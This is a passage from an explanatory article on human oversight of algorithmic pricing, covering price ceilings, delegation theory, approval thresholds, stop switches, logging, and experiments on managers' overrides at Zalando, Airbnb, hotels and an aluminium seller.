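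Guardrails also restrict what pricing software can learn from its own sales. If the ceiling for a kettle is €55 and demand has risen so much that €70 would be the best price, the records will show kettles selling quickly at €55, but not how they would sell at €60. Someone therefore has to revisit the limits from time to time, and perhaps allow a few prices beyond them as a test.

### The book about flies

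In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he watched the page and worked out what was happening.

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The product of these two multipliers is 1.2684, so both prices rose by about 26.8% in each cycle. Starting from $1,730,045.91, two full cycles should bring bordeebook's price to about $3,536,674, and Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57. Eight more cycles give $23.7 million, the price at its peak on 18 April.

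Each rule was reasonable by itself, but together they drove prices up. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin. If two sellers each undercut the other by 0.17%, prices would instead fall until one of them reached a price floor.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. Nobody seems to have recorded where the rise began. If it began at those two prices, it would have taken about 51 cycles, or seven weeks, to reach the peak. A ceiling on bordeebook's price would have stopped it much sooner:

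| Ceiling | Cycle in which it takes effect |
|---|---|
| $200 | 2nd |
| $1,000 | 9th |
| $10,000 | 19th |
| $1 million | 38th |

A ceiling for one seller would have been enough. With bordeebook stuck at $200, profnath would have settled at $199.66.

Some other plausible limits would have failed. A rule against bordeebook charging more than 30% above its rival would have allowed every price in the sequence, because bordeebook always charged about 27% more. Limiting its increases to 10% a week would only have slowed the rise, and the price would still have passed $1,000 in the 22nd week. The limit has to depend on something the two sellers' rules don't affect, such as the price of a used copy.

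The episode did little harm beyond the publicity. According to Gregory (2011), in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, Eisen posted his account on 22 April and CNN reported it three days later. But a bookseller who capped every out-of-print title at $200 would eventually sell a rare first edition for a fraction of its value.

### When a ceiling beats both freedom and a fixed price

A ceiling on prices can help even when the software works correctly. The theory of optimal delegation, which the economist Bengt Holmström introduced in the 1970s, concerns how far to restrict someone who knows more than you do but wants something slightly different. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) sets out the assumptions of his basic model, which translate easily to pricing.

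Prices are scaled so that the lowest plausible price is 0 and the highest is 1. The firm's ideal price, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. θ is available to the agent but not to the firm, and the agent's objective leads it to charge θ + b, where b is a fixed upward bias. The firm's loss is the square of the difference between the actual price and θ, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

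With a ceiling c, the agent charges θ + b as long as that is below c, and the firm loses b². For higher values of θ it charges c, and the firm loses (c − θ)². Averaging over all values of θ gives

expected loss = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3.

The expected loss is smallest when (1 − c)² = b², which gives a ceiling of 1 − b. The loss is then b² − 4b³/3, provided b is no more than one half. In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) explain this result with a more general condition, that the best ceiling is the price the firm would choose if it knew only that the ceiling was binding. With b = 0.1, a ceiling of 0.9 binds when θ is above 0.8, and the average θ in that range is also 0.9.

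| Bias b | Loss with no ceiling | Best ceiling | Loss with best ceiling | Loss with a fixed price of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.7 | 0.0540 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

At b = 0.1, letting the agent adjust the price to what it knows removes most of the loss from a fixed price, and adding a ceiling removes only 13% of the remaining loss. The ceiling matters more at b = 0.3, where an unrestricted agent does worse than a fixed price but an agent with a ceiling does better than either. At b = 0.5, the firm may as well set the price itself.

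The toaster shop fits this model exactly. Suppose the owner wants λ = 1, but her agent maximises profit alone. The shop sells a − p toasters a week at price p, where a depends on the week's demand and is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120. The owner's ideal price is a/2 + 5 euros, but the agent charges a/2 + 10, which is always €5 too high. This is a loss of €50 a week by her objective. A ceiling of €60 reduces the average loss to about €33, whereas fixing the price at €55 raises it to about €67.

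Instead of setting a ceiling, the owner could simply enter λ = 1, or subtract €5 from every price if she knows they are all €5 too high. An employee might respond by adding €5 to his proposals, but ordinary pricing software wouldn't. So for software, the theory supports a ceiling mainly when the firm suspects the direction of the pricing error but can't measure or correct it.

Unlike the agent in the model, real agents estimate demand instead of knowing it, so they can set prices too high or too low. An agent that maximises revenue tends to set low prices, so it needs a price floor. A learning agent's bias may change from month to month, so a ceiling set last year may no longer be right.

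The ceiling also depends on how likely each value of θ is. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) found that, under certain conditions, allowing every price within a range is best when the two sides' preferences are similar enough, and applied this to the regulation of a monopolist. But similar preferences aren't always sufficient. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example with b = 0.1 in which the firm's ideal price is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability. If the firm permits only those two prices, the agent picks the right one each time. If the firm instead sets a ceiling of 0.9, the agent charges 0.5 when it should charge 0.4, and no other ceiling does better. A hotel with clearly separate quiet and busy nights might therefore do better with two permitted prices than with a range.

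A firm entering a new market may not know how likely each level of demand is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a firm in this position that wants to minimize its worst possible loss. The paper shows that when b is at most one half, no fixed set of permitted prices gives a smaller worst loss than complete freedom. Any set that lets the agent respond to demand exposes the firm to the full bias b at some level of demand. A ceiling can still be useful, because with b = 0.1, a ceiling of 0.9 has the same worst loss as no ceiling, 0.01, and a smaller average loss if θ is uniform. A ceiling of 0.8 would be riskier, with a worst loss of 0.04.

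He and colleagues find that a firm can reduce its worst-case loss by setting the agent's price limits at random. In their best scheme, the agent can always charge a low default price, can never charge the prices just above it, and can sometimes charge a range of higher prices. Few retailers are likely to set limits at random. Blocking the prices just above the default is more practical, since the agent then keeps the default price unless demand justifies a substantial increase.

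### Approval thresholds

Guardrails forbid some prices outright, while approval thresholds let the agent use certain prices only after a person agrees. Approval thresholds suit decisions that are occasionally right but expensive when wrong. A manufacturer might let its agent offer discounts of up to 10% on supply contracts and require a sales manager's approval for anything larger. This limits how much a single bad contract can cost, but it delays the larger discounts, and some customers will buy elsewhere while they wait.

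Thresholds can also distort the prices below them. If quotes with discounts above 10% wait two days for approval and lose customers, an agent that learns from completed sales will learn to offer 9.9%, even to customers who needed 12% or would have accepted 5%. When a threshold limits price changes, several smaller changes can add up to more than the limit. Two increases of 10% will both pass a rule that stops changes above 15%, although together they raise the price by 21%. Comparing each new price with the last one a person approved, rather than with yesterday's price, prevents this.

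### An escalation rule with numbers

Escalation rules apply when the agent's information or judgement is suspect, whether or not the price is large. A missing feed of rivals' prices or a police warning to avoid central Sydney could trigger one. Rules that catch more mistakes usually also give the reviewer more false alarms.

Suppose that 1% of prices at the retailer with 40,000 products are wrong each week. A wrong price on one of the 4,000 best-selling products loses €148 a week, as with the kettle, and a wrong price on any other product loses €5. A reviewer spends five minutes on each price sent to her, which costs €2.50, and fixes four-fifths of the errors she sees.

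One possible rule holds back any price that differs by more than 15% from the last approved price. In a hypothetical case, this rule catches 60% of the wrong prices but also stops 2% of the right ones, while a looser 25% rule catches 40% of the wrong prices and stops 0.5% of the right ones.

| Rule | Prices held each week | Real errors among them | Reviewer's hours | Loss prevented | Cost of review |
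|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, all products | 1,032 | 240 | 86 | €3,706 | €2,580 |
| 25%, all products | 358 | 160 | 30 | €2,470 | €895 |
| 15%, best-sellers only | 103 | 24 | 9 | €2,842 | €258 |

The best of the three rules catches the fewest errors. It skips 90% of the catalogue, where a mistake costs little more than the time needed to check it. About three-quarters of the prices it flags for review are still false alarms. That is acceptable on these figures, but a reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may start approving prices without checking them.

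The false alarms also delay good price changes. Cutting the kettle's price to €45 was worth €58 a week. If each of the 79 false alarms on best-sellers delays a change of that value by a day, the retailer loses about €650. That is more than the reviewer's wages, so speeding up the review may be worth more than making it cheaper.

The workload will also rise above nine hours at times. If a supplier raises its prices and a quarter of the best-sellers need increases of more than 15%, the rule will hold back about 1,000 prices, which would take 83 hours to review. The firm has to decide in advance what happens to products waiting for approval. Keeping the old price is safe in an ordinary week, but just after a jump in costs it may mean selling below cost.

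The rule also misses 16 wrong prices on best-sellers each week, and the retailer won't know this unless it checks some of the prices that passed. About 0.4% of those are wrong. A sample of 1,000 would turn up four errors and take another 83 hours, so it makes sense as an occasional test of the rule. (Bordeebook's price rose by 26.8% a cycle, so either rule would have flagged it on the first day. A 30% rule that compared each price with the previous one would never have done so.)

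### Release against a control group

An agent can pass every check and still make less money than the system it replaced. Releasing it on a few products first limits any losses, and similar products left on the old prices provide a comparison. But if the agent earns an extra €1 per product per week, leaving 2,000 of the retailer's 40,000 products on the old prices costs €2,000 a week.

Choosing the control group is hard because customers can switch between products in the two groups. Suppose two kettles each sell 100 a week, and the agent cuts the price of one. That kettle now sells 30 more, 20 to new customers and 10 to people who would have bought the other kettle, which now sells 90. Comparing the two kettles gives an estimated effect of 40 extra sales, but cutting both prices would add only about 20 sales for each.

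Airbnb has measured how much listings in a pricing experiment affect one another's bookings. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) grouped listings that the same guests tended to view. In some groups they assigned each listing separately to a higher or lower booking fee, and in others they gave every listing the same treatment. They estimated, by comparing the two methods, that about a third of the drop in bookings measured when listings were assigned separately came from listings affecting one another.

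A repeat of the experiment tested a new version of Airbnb's pricing algorithm that suggested higher prices on average. Testing listing by listing showed a clear loss of bookings, while testing whole groups of listings showed a smaller loss that could have been due to chance. The experiment was too small to show that the two results differed. If they did, a manager relying on the listing-by-listing test would have overestimated the harm from higher prices and might have rejected a good update. But testing whole groups gives less precise results from the same number of listings, and most companies' testing tools don't support it.

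### Totals, the stop switch and the log

Keeping some shops on the old system as a control group makes it easier to spot gradual changes in overall figures after the release. If average prices in poor neighbourhoods rise by 6%, a manager can check whether they rose as much in the control shops. A report on 30 figures is still only useful if somebody has the time and authority to act on it.

A stop switch deals with failures that a monthly report would catch too late. It is often cheap to use. If automated pricing earns the retailer an extra €40,000 a week, turning it off for an hour costs about €240, so night staff should be free to do so whenever they suspect a fault, without a director's approval. The switch also needs prices to fall back on, and the last ones a person approved are usually better than the current ones. Freezing current prices would have kept the fly book at $23.7 million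 and locked in Uber's surge fares during the siege. A separate switch for each region or product group would let Uber stop surge pricing in central Sydney while leaving it running in Melbourne.

The log lets people work out afterwards why a customer paid a particular price. It needs to record the agent's proposal, the price that took effect, the data behind it, the version of the objective and limits in force, and the name of anyone who changed or approved it. Storage costs little, but a larger drawback is that a complete log will also record management's mistakes, including any overlays like those alleged at Zillow.

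An entry marked "approved" doesn't prove that anyone considered the price. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran a prototype of their system 150 times with a script that approved every request for human review, and the log recorded those approvals. The runs show that software can reliably pause for a decision, but not whether human review improves the decision. A pricing log should at least record whether a person or a script approved each price and how long the person spent, so that the firm can spot approvals made too quickly for anyone to have considered the price, such as 400 in a minute.

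### Airbnb's Smart Pricing

Holtz and colleagues describe two Airbnb tools that use the same pricing model, which draws on local supply and demand. Price Tips, launched in June 2015, shows hosts the chance of a booking for each night on their calendar and suggests a price, which they have to accept manually. Smart Pricing, launched five months later, applies Airbnb's recommended prices automatically once a host turns it on, within constraints the host has set.

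With Smart Pricing, the host doesn't have to accept a price for every night, but Airbnb still sets the model's objective. Holtz and colleagues, two of whom worked at Airbnb, write that the suggestions are meant to serve each host's objectives, not those of the marketplace as a whole. But the two sides' interests can differ, because Airbnb collects a fee on every booking while the host pays for cleaning and wear. If those cost €40, a booking at €45 earns the host €5 at most, and Airbnb still gets its fee. A host who worries about this can set a minimum price without knowing anything about the model. The theory of delegation suggests that a minimum is the right kind of limit for an agent that may tend to price too low.

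### A rental system with human approval

*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (Miroshnichenko, 2026) describes a system that keeps a person in charge of every price. The system calculates a proposed price for each night by multiplying three numbers. The first is the market rate among comparable properties. The second, updated monthly, is a language model's assessment of how the property compares with its competitors, based on reviews and location. The third is a daily signal based on how full the competitors are, how soon the night is, and whether it is a single empty night between two bookings. For properties with at least four rooms, the signal also reflects how many of their own rooms have sold.

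Suppose an empty night is three days away, with bookings on either side. The market rate is €120, the language model's multiplier is 1.10, and competitors are 80% full. With the system's default settings, high demand raises the price by 3%, the single empty night lowers it by 10%, and the short notice lowers it by about 2%. The daily signal is therefore 0.907, and the proposed price is about €120. The owner can accept, change or reject this price.

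The system keeps the daily signal between 0.82 and 1.22, so on this night it can't propose less than €108 or more than €161. This limit makes sense for the part that changes most often, but it doesn't protect against errors in the other two. If the language model returned 11.0 instead of 1.10, the proposal would be almost €1,200 and the daily signal would still be within its range. The market rate could also drift upward if the comparable properties used similar software and each aimed slightly above the average, so that their prices climbed together like those of the two booksellers. In both cases the only protection left is the owner's approval, and an absolute price ceiling would be easy to add.

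Approving every price is realistic for the property in Miroshnichenko's study because it has two rooms and needed only 1,461 nightly prices in four years. The system records both the proposed price and the one the owner chose, which matters because overrides also affect what the algorithm learns.

Miroshnichenko argues that approval can also help the algorithm learn faster. If the same owner approved prices under the old system and the new one, the old records should be a good guide to how the new one will work, and the algorithm could learn from them without the usual statistical corrections. He reports that this cuts the number of bookings it needs before pricing well from about 150 to 30. However, his tests used simulated bookings. The argument also has a gap, since he concedes in an appendix that the final prices under the two systems need not match unless both systems propose the same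 prices. He also interprets a p-value of 0.000 from a statistical comparison of the final prices as a strong match, when a value that low normally means that the two sets differ.

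## Do human overrides improve an algorithm's prices?

On average, overrides seem to do little for profit, but some raise it substantially while others reduce it. Firms can partly predict which overrides will help. The best evidence comes from the fashion retailer Zalando, which switched off its managers' overrides on randomly chosen groups of products and compared the results.

### How Zalando sets a price

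Zalando uses default automation. Every product starts at full price, and software later starts setting a discount of 0 to 70%, separately for each country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes the weekly routine. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando. A forecasting model predicts each product's unit sales in each country at 15 discount levels. An optimiser then chooses a level for each product to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Its guardrails include a maximum discount and a maximum weekly price change. Zalando needs them because the forecasts can be unreliable. Most products rarely sell, and fashions change before much sales history builds up.

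Category managers then review the software's prices. Each follows one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and can propose a bigger discount, but not a smaller one, where she thinks the software has missed something, often a trend that has left Zalando with too much stock. She proposes the same discount in every country where Zalando sells the product. Pricing managers in each country approve or reject these proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts fits the country's limits, but they don't check individual prices.

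In Huelden and colleagues' study of the system, human discounts covered about 7% of daily prices and accounted for 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. A euro of sales at a manager's price brought in less than half as much profit as a euro at the software's price. The managers may have picked products that were already doing poorly, so this doesn't show that they were wrong.

### Blocking the overrides that looked worst

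Zalando began with a cautious pilot. For each override, Huelden and colleagues used the company's own tools to predict the profit margin at the manager's price and at the software's. They included only the half of the overrides that looked worst by this comparison, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries, or 124,923 product-country combinations. They sorted these into clusters of similar products, for the same reason that Airbnb's experimenters grouped listings. For 15 days, Zalando blocked the overrides in a random half of the clusters and applied them as usual in the rest, without the category managers' knowledge.

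Blocking the overrides raised prices by about 36% (the paper reports a log change of 0.305). Unit sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, while profit rose by 237%.

Blocking a manager's override can nearly triple profit while cutting revenue by more than half. Suppose a jacket costs the shop €20. The shop sells 35 a week at the software's price of €28.50 and 100 at the manager's price of €21, about the same proportions as in the pilot. The software's price brings in about €1,000 of revenue and €298 of profit, while the manager's brings in €2,100 of revenue but only €100 of profit. Blocking her override raises profit by 198%, mostly because her price left so little profit.

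Something similar happened at Zalando, where Huelden and colleagues split the pilot's products into two halves by the predicted quality of the override. They mention in a footnote that, with overrides in place, one half would have made a profit and the other a loss. Their published ratios imply that if blocking the overrides gained €100 on an average product in the worse half, it gained about €42 in the better half. On the same scale, the worse half would have made or lost about €69 per product with the overrides, and the better half about €9.

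The paper doesn't report which half was losing money, but it was probably the one with the worse overrides. If so, blocking them turned an average loss of €30 into a profit of €41, and the 237% is that €71 gain divided by the €30 loss. The gain is well established, with a 95% confidence interval from about 178% to 295%. But other retailers shouldn't expect their profits to triple, because the percentage depends heavily on the small base.

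### Blocking every override

The pilot couldn't show whether overrides were bad in general, because it left out the ones that looked good. Zalando therefore ran a larger experiment on 650,000 products in eight countries, about five million product-country combinations. For 13 days it blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. The table gives the effects of blocking, so a negative number means that the managers' overrides had been increasing that quantity.

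| Products | Unit sales | Revenue | Profit | 95% range for profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range | −5.5% | −3.7% | −3.6% | −9% to +2% |
| All products with an override | −39.4% | −38.1% | −12.7% | −29% to +4% |
| Worse half of overrides | −26.9% | −20.9% | +10.5% | −9% to +30% |
| Better half of overrides | −49.6% | −51.2% | −32.1% | −54% to −11% |

Huelden and colleagues found that blocking managers' overrides had no significant effect on profit across all the overridden products. But the range of estimated effects extends much further below zero than above it, so the overrides are more likely to have helped than hurt. The only clear result for profit is in the better half, where blocking the managers reduced Zalando's profit on those products by about a third.

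The result for the worse half is harder to reconcile with the pilot. Huelden and colleagues selected both groups in the same way, yet blocking raised profit by 237% in the pilot and by 10.5% here. They attribute the lack of a significant result to a smaller sample, but the range ends at 30%, which rules out an effect close to the pilot's. One likely reason for the difference is that the managers' discounts were smaller this time, since blocking them raised prices by about 15%, compared with 36% in the pilot. Profit before blocking may also have been higher. Even within one company, bad overrides can reduce profit by very different amounts from one fortnight to another.

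Zalando's optimiser also has a revenue target. Blocking overrides removed 38% of the revenue from the affected products, which the company would have to make up elsewhere. In the experiment, average prices across the whole range fell by 0.3% in the treatment group, and Huelden and colleagues think the software was compensating for the missing discounts. For a firm that puts some weight on revenue, like the toaster shop with a λ above zero, the overrides in the larger experiment look better than they do on profit alone.

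### Why some overrides worked

The ranking that separated good overrides from bad ones came from Zalando's own forecasts and didn't use the managers' knowledge of fashion. These forecasts could favour a price the optimiser had rejected, probably because of the software's guardrails. Suppose the software can't change a discount by more than 20 points a week. If a coat is at full price and the forecast favours a 50% discount, the software stops at 20%, but a manager can go straight to 50%.

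Huelden and colleagues believe this accounts for the profitable overrides. The limits exist because a forecast can be badly wrong about an untried discount, and someone who knows the product can judge whether the risk is worth taking. They didn't test this explanation. If they are right, the managers helped partly by letting the company act on a forecast it already had, and Zalando could get some of the same benefit by loosening the weekly limit on products whose forecasts have been reliable.

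The most likely problem with the bad overrides is that managers set the same discount in every country. In both experiments, blocking overrides made discounts vary more from country to country. Suppose a coat has a full price of €100 everywhere, and its best price this week is €86 in Germany and €70 in Poland. As in the toaster shop, a price that is off by some number of euros costs the square of that number, in euros, each week. The software doesn't account for the coat going out of fashion, so it charges €4 too much in both countries, which costs €32 in total. The manager has noticed the change in fashion and sets a 30% discount everywhere. The resulting €70 price is right for Poland but €16 too low for Germany, which costs €256.

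The manager was right about the fashion, but her override made the prices worse. With this gap between the two countries, it helps only if the software's prices are more than about €11 too high. If she could instead take a further €4 off the software's price in each country, both prices would be correct. Zalando's rule saves managers time, which matters when an average category contains about 39,000 products, but it makes good information much less useful.

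### The same salesperson, made consistent

People can also price badly by making different decisions in similar cases. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer measured the cost of this inconsistency unusually directly, working with an American company that sells aluminium to small and medium-sized industrial firms. The company has thousands of products and no price list, and its 17 salespeople decide each quote themselves.

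Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a statistical model of each salesperson's past pricing instead of calculating the most profitable price. The model estimated how much weight she gave to the size of the order, the cost of the metal, the client's history and so on, and applied those weights to new orders. It had less information than she did. For example, she could raise the price if a client on the phone sounded desperate for a delivery, but the model had no access to the call. Its advantage was that it always gave identical orders the same price.

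They tested the models for eight business days on 2,075 quotes. Each salesperson entered her own price first. For a random 58% of quotes, she then received an email with her model's price and could accept it, keep her own price or enter a different one. For the rest, the email showed only her own price, so she had a second look at every quote. Profit per product quoted was $10.95 (11%) higher with the recommendation.

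The size of this gain is a little surprising, because salespeople moved towards the recommended price in only 19.5% of quotes. If the whole gain came from those quotes, it was worth about $56 per product, on an average profit of about $100. The salespeople may have followed the model mainly when a lot of money was at stake, or the gain over the eight days may have been luck.

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer's simulations give smaller numbers. Using the models' prices for every quote would raise expected profit by 4.9% compared with the salespeople's own prices. The researchers also trained a program to assign each quote to the salesperson or her model, depending on which it predicted would do better. This raised expected profit by 7.8%. The program tended to give salespeople the complicated orders, such as those with several items or with metal that needed processing. These figures depend on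 an estimate of how clients would have reacted to prices that nobody offered them, but they suggest that most of the salespeople's adjustments on ordinary orders were noise, meaning variation unrelated to the right price, and that their judgement was useful on unusual ones.

### What to do with a noisy override

Noisy overrides can still contain information. Suppose the software's price for a toaster is typically €4 away from the best price because it lacks information that only the manager has. Her override corrects this error completely but adds a random error, also typically €4. The shop loses an average of €16 a week whether it ignores her override or follows it, but only €8 if it sets the price halfway between the software's price and hers.

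More generally, let S be the typical size of the correction she knows about and N the typical size of her random error, both measured as standard deviations. If the two are unrelated, the best policy is to move the price by this fraction of the change she proposes:

S² / (S² + N²).

With N at €8, following her in full costs €64 a week, compared with €16 for ignoring her. Moving a fifth of the way towards her price costs €12.80, a saving that a firm loses if it can only accept or reject overrides. To make partial moves, the firm needs estimates of S and N. The formula is wrong for cases like a rival's closure, where she knows exactly what has happened and the firm should use her price.

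The size of the change may help to distinguish these cases. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer cite research on sales forecasting in which experts' large adjustments to a statistical forecast improved it, but their small ones didn't. People usually have a reason for changing a forecast by 40%, but may change it by 2% without one. However, that research concerned forecasts, and a large discount at Zalando could come from treating one country's problem as if every country had it.

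### Hotel managers who rarely change a price

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine hotels where managers had good information but seldom used it. Software from an outside company recommended room prices, and managers decided whether to adopt them. The recommendation for a given room and arrival date changed about four times as often as the actual price, which managers updated about once a month. When they updated it, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time. Copying took one click, while choosing a different price meant opening other screens and typing it in.

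Garcia and colleagues argue that the software company has a reason to exaggerate its recommendations because the manager's time is limited. Suppose a room costs €100 a night and the best price is €110. Both the hotel and the software company want the hotel to earn more, but only the manager has to spend time changing the price, and she may not bother for €10. A recommendation of €112 makes the change look more urgent.

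Managers may learn to expect this exaggeration, but that doesn't solve the problem. If they assume that the software exaggerates every change by a factor of 1.2, they will read an unexaggerated recommendation of €110 as a sign that the best price is about €108. The company therefore has to keep exaggerating to convey its actual estimate, and managers who copy the recommendation charge €112 instead of €110.

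Garcia and colleagues estimated the figure of 1.2 for the nine hotels together, with individual hotels ranging from 1.05 to 1.5. They inferred it from recommendations, prices and bookings, and did not show that anyone had programmed the software to exaggerate. One clue is that when managers typed in their own price, they moved it by only 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation. Caution alone could explain that, but it less easily explains why the same managers copied the recommendation even more often, 95% of the time, when it differed from the current price by more than 10%. In their model, this happens because managers tend to make large changes when they are busy, and busy managers click to accept the recommendation instead of typing a price.

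Compared with never changing a price, the managers' decisions reduced the loss from wrong prices by only an estimated 1 to 2%. Letting the software set every price would have reduced it by 4 to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of that improvement comes from changing prices more often, another 10% from removing the exaggeration, and the rest from saving the managers the effort of processing information.

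These estimates make a strong case against recommendation mode but a weaker one against overrides. If the algorithm's prices took effect by default, the hotels would get the more frequent price changes, and managers could still override them. The company would also have less reason to exaggerate, because it would no longer need to persuade anyone to act.

### Distrust, or just inertia?

Researchers often attribute overrides to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms that can set in after someone has seen one make a mistake. Category managers at Zalando showed some of this, telling Huelden and colleagues that they distrusted the software partly because they couldn't see how it arrived at its prices. But how often people follow an algorithm depends on what happens when they do nothing, so it is a poor measure of trust.

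| Firm | Price if the person does nothing | How often people left it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Zalando | The software's new price | About 93% of daily prices |
| Aluminium retailer | The salesperson's own price | About 80% of quotes with a recommendation, counting any moved away from it |
| Nine hotels | The old price | About three in four changes to a recommendation |

People everywhere may mostly stick with the price already on the screen, which would explain these figures more simply than the idea that Zalando's managers trust their software and the aluminium salespeople don't. Mental workload also affects how managers respond to recommended prices, according to Garcia and colleagues, who cite *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's study of managers at a large fashion retailer during its sales campaigns.

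The choice of default is therefore likely to change prices more than any attempt to gain managers' trust. Trust still matters when a firm introduces the software. In the laboratory, Normann and colleagues found that people were more willing to adopt a pricing algorithm if they could overrule it, so the right to override may be worth keeping even if few people use it well.

### Rationing overrides

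Zalando's experiments suggest that blocking overrides the forecast scores badly could improve the ones that remain. But the filter relies on the software's demand forecast, so it can reject an override because the manager used information missing from that forecast. When the toaster shop's rival closed for repairs, raising the price from €60 to €70 gained the shop €100 that week. The filter would have blocked the increase because the software forecast that it would lose €100.

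Another method is to limit how many overrides people can make and let them choose where to use them. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this with 553 workers at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines. The algorithm decided how much stock to put in each machine, and the experiment didn't involve prices. The researchers randomly assigned workers to groups that couldn't override the algorithm, could override it freely, or could reduce the amounts for at most two products per machine.

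Unlimited overrides cut stock by 1.95%, but sales also fell by 1.19%. When workers were limited to two overrides, they chose the products better, so stock still fell by 1.28%, about two-thirds as much, and sales didn't fall. The gains were largest for experienced workers and for products whose sales were still growing, where past data are presumably a weaker guide.

A limit on overrides is easy to apply and requires no forecast of which ones will work. It might work differently for pricing, because a vending machine worker can see the shelf in front of her, while a category manager at Zalando is looking at thousands of products on a screen. A limit could also prevent the manager from correcting prices when a whole category is wrong at once, such as winter coats in a warm November. A retailer could combine the two methods by filtering most overrides and giving each manager a few per week that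 the filter can't block. She would then have to choose the overrides she was most sure of.

### What the software learns from being overruled

An override also changes the sales data the software learns from. Maxime Cohen of the consultancy CRA, working with Liting Chen, Sentao Miao and Yining Wang, found that early overrides are valuable because they improve what the algorithm learns, and that later ones are most valuable when they correct its errors (CRA, *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing*, 2026).

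The toaster shop shows how this can happen. Real demand is 100 − p, each toaster costs €20, and the best price is €60. Suppose the agent starts with an estimated demand of 180 − 3p. It calculates a best price of €40 and forecasts 60 sales a week. The shop does sell 60 toasters at €40, because the two formulas agree at that price. Each week's sales match the forecast, so the agent keeps charging €40 and the shop keeps earning €400 a week less than it could.

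If a manager sets the price at €50 for one week, the agent expects 30 sales and the shop makes 50. With results at two different prices, the agent can work out the real demand and move to €60. Even a foolish override would have helped. At €30 the shop would have earned only €700 that week, €500 less than at €40, but the agent would have learned the same thing, and the extra €400 a week would have repaid the loss in less than two weeks. (Real sales vary by chance, so the agent would need more than one such week.)

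Once the agent's estimate of demand is accurate, cutting the price to €30 costs €900 a week and doesn't improve the estimate. An override at that point makes sense only if the manager knows that something has changed. This fits another finding CRA reports, that people and software together can do better than either alone only if the manager's judgement differs enough from the software's to improve learning without being too biased. If the manager also always chose €40, for example, her choices would never reveal the agent's mistake.

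The value of early overrides isn't a strong argument for human judgement, because the firm could get the same information by having the software try a few random prices. Random prices also give cleaner data, since managers often override for reasons that themselves affect sales. Suppose that a shop charged €60 last week and sold 40 toasters. This week the manager knows that a rival is closed, so she raises the price to €70 and sells 50. Her decision is a good one, but an agent with only price and sales data will link the €10 increase to the 10 extra sales. If it treats the increase as the cause, it will raise the price again next week, when the rival has reopened.

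The remedy is to record why she changed the price and treat that week's sales separately. Miroshnichenko proposes that his rental system learn less from nights when the owner overrode the price. But he gives those nights a weight of −0.5, which pushes the system's estimates away from what happened on those nights instead of reducing their influence. A weight between 0 and 1 would do what he describes.

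Recording overrides doesn't show what the software's price would have earned. To find that out, a firm has to leave some overrides unapplied at random, as Zalando did. A firm could do this permanently with, say, one override in ten, and keep checking whether its managers' judgement was improving or getting worse.

Only a large firm can learn much this way. Zalando's larger experiment had 2.7 million daily observations of products with overrides, and the range for the overrides' effect on profit was still 33 percentage points wide. With a hundredth of the data, the range would be about ten times as wide and practically useless. A smaller firm has to judge overrides by the reasons behind them. If the reason is "The rival is closed until Friday", someone can check it, and the firm knows when the override should end. A manager who says "This feels too expensive" may be right, but if he says it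 about a different tenth of the products every week, it is probably noise.

### What two weeks of profit leave out

The Zalando experiments lasted 15 and 13 days, and the aluminium experiment lasted eight days. Some of the most important effects of an override take longer than that to appear.

Unsold stock is the clearest case. In the jacket example, blocking the manager's discount raised the week's profit from €100 to €298, but it also left 65 more jackets in the warehouse that the shop had already paid for. Her price would have brought in €2,100 in cash, compared with about €1,000 at the software's price, so blocking her pays only if the shop can later sell those 65 jackets for an average of at least about €17. That may be easy in October but impossible in March, when winter is ending. Zalando's managers often stepped in because of excess stock, and it's unclear from the paper whether its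 profit figures account for the unsold clothes. Some of the 237% could therefore reflect costs that Zalando had only postponed.

Discounts can also have the opposite effect over time, because shoppers who see a manager's 50% discount every January may stop buying coats in December. If so, lost later sales offset part of the gain from even the profitable overrides in Zalando's larger experiment. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show which effect is larger.

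Short experiments are also unlikely to include a disaster. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention an incident in which automatic repricing set thousands of products at £0.01 and cost small sellers up to £100,000. If such an incident happens once in five years, a 13-day experiment has less than a 1% chance of including it, so the results would probably leave out any money managers save by catching one. This risk is a good reason to have people monitor prices, but a weak reason to let them override weekly discounts on boots. A price floor would also stop £0.01 prices faster than a category manager could.

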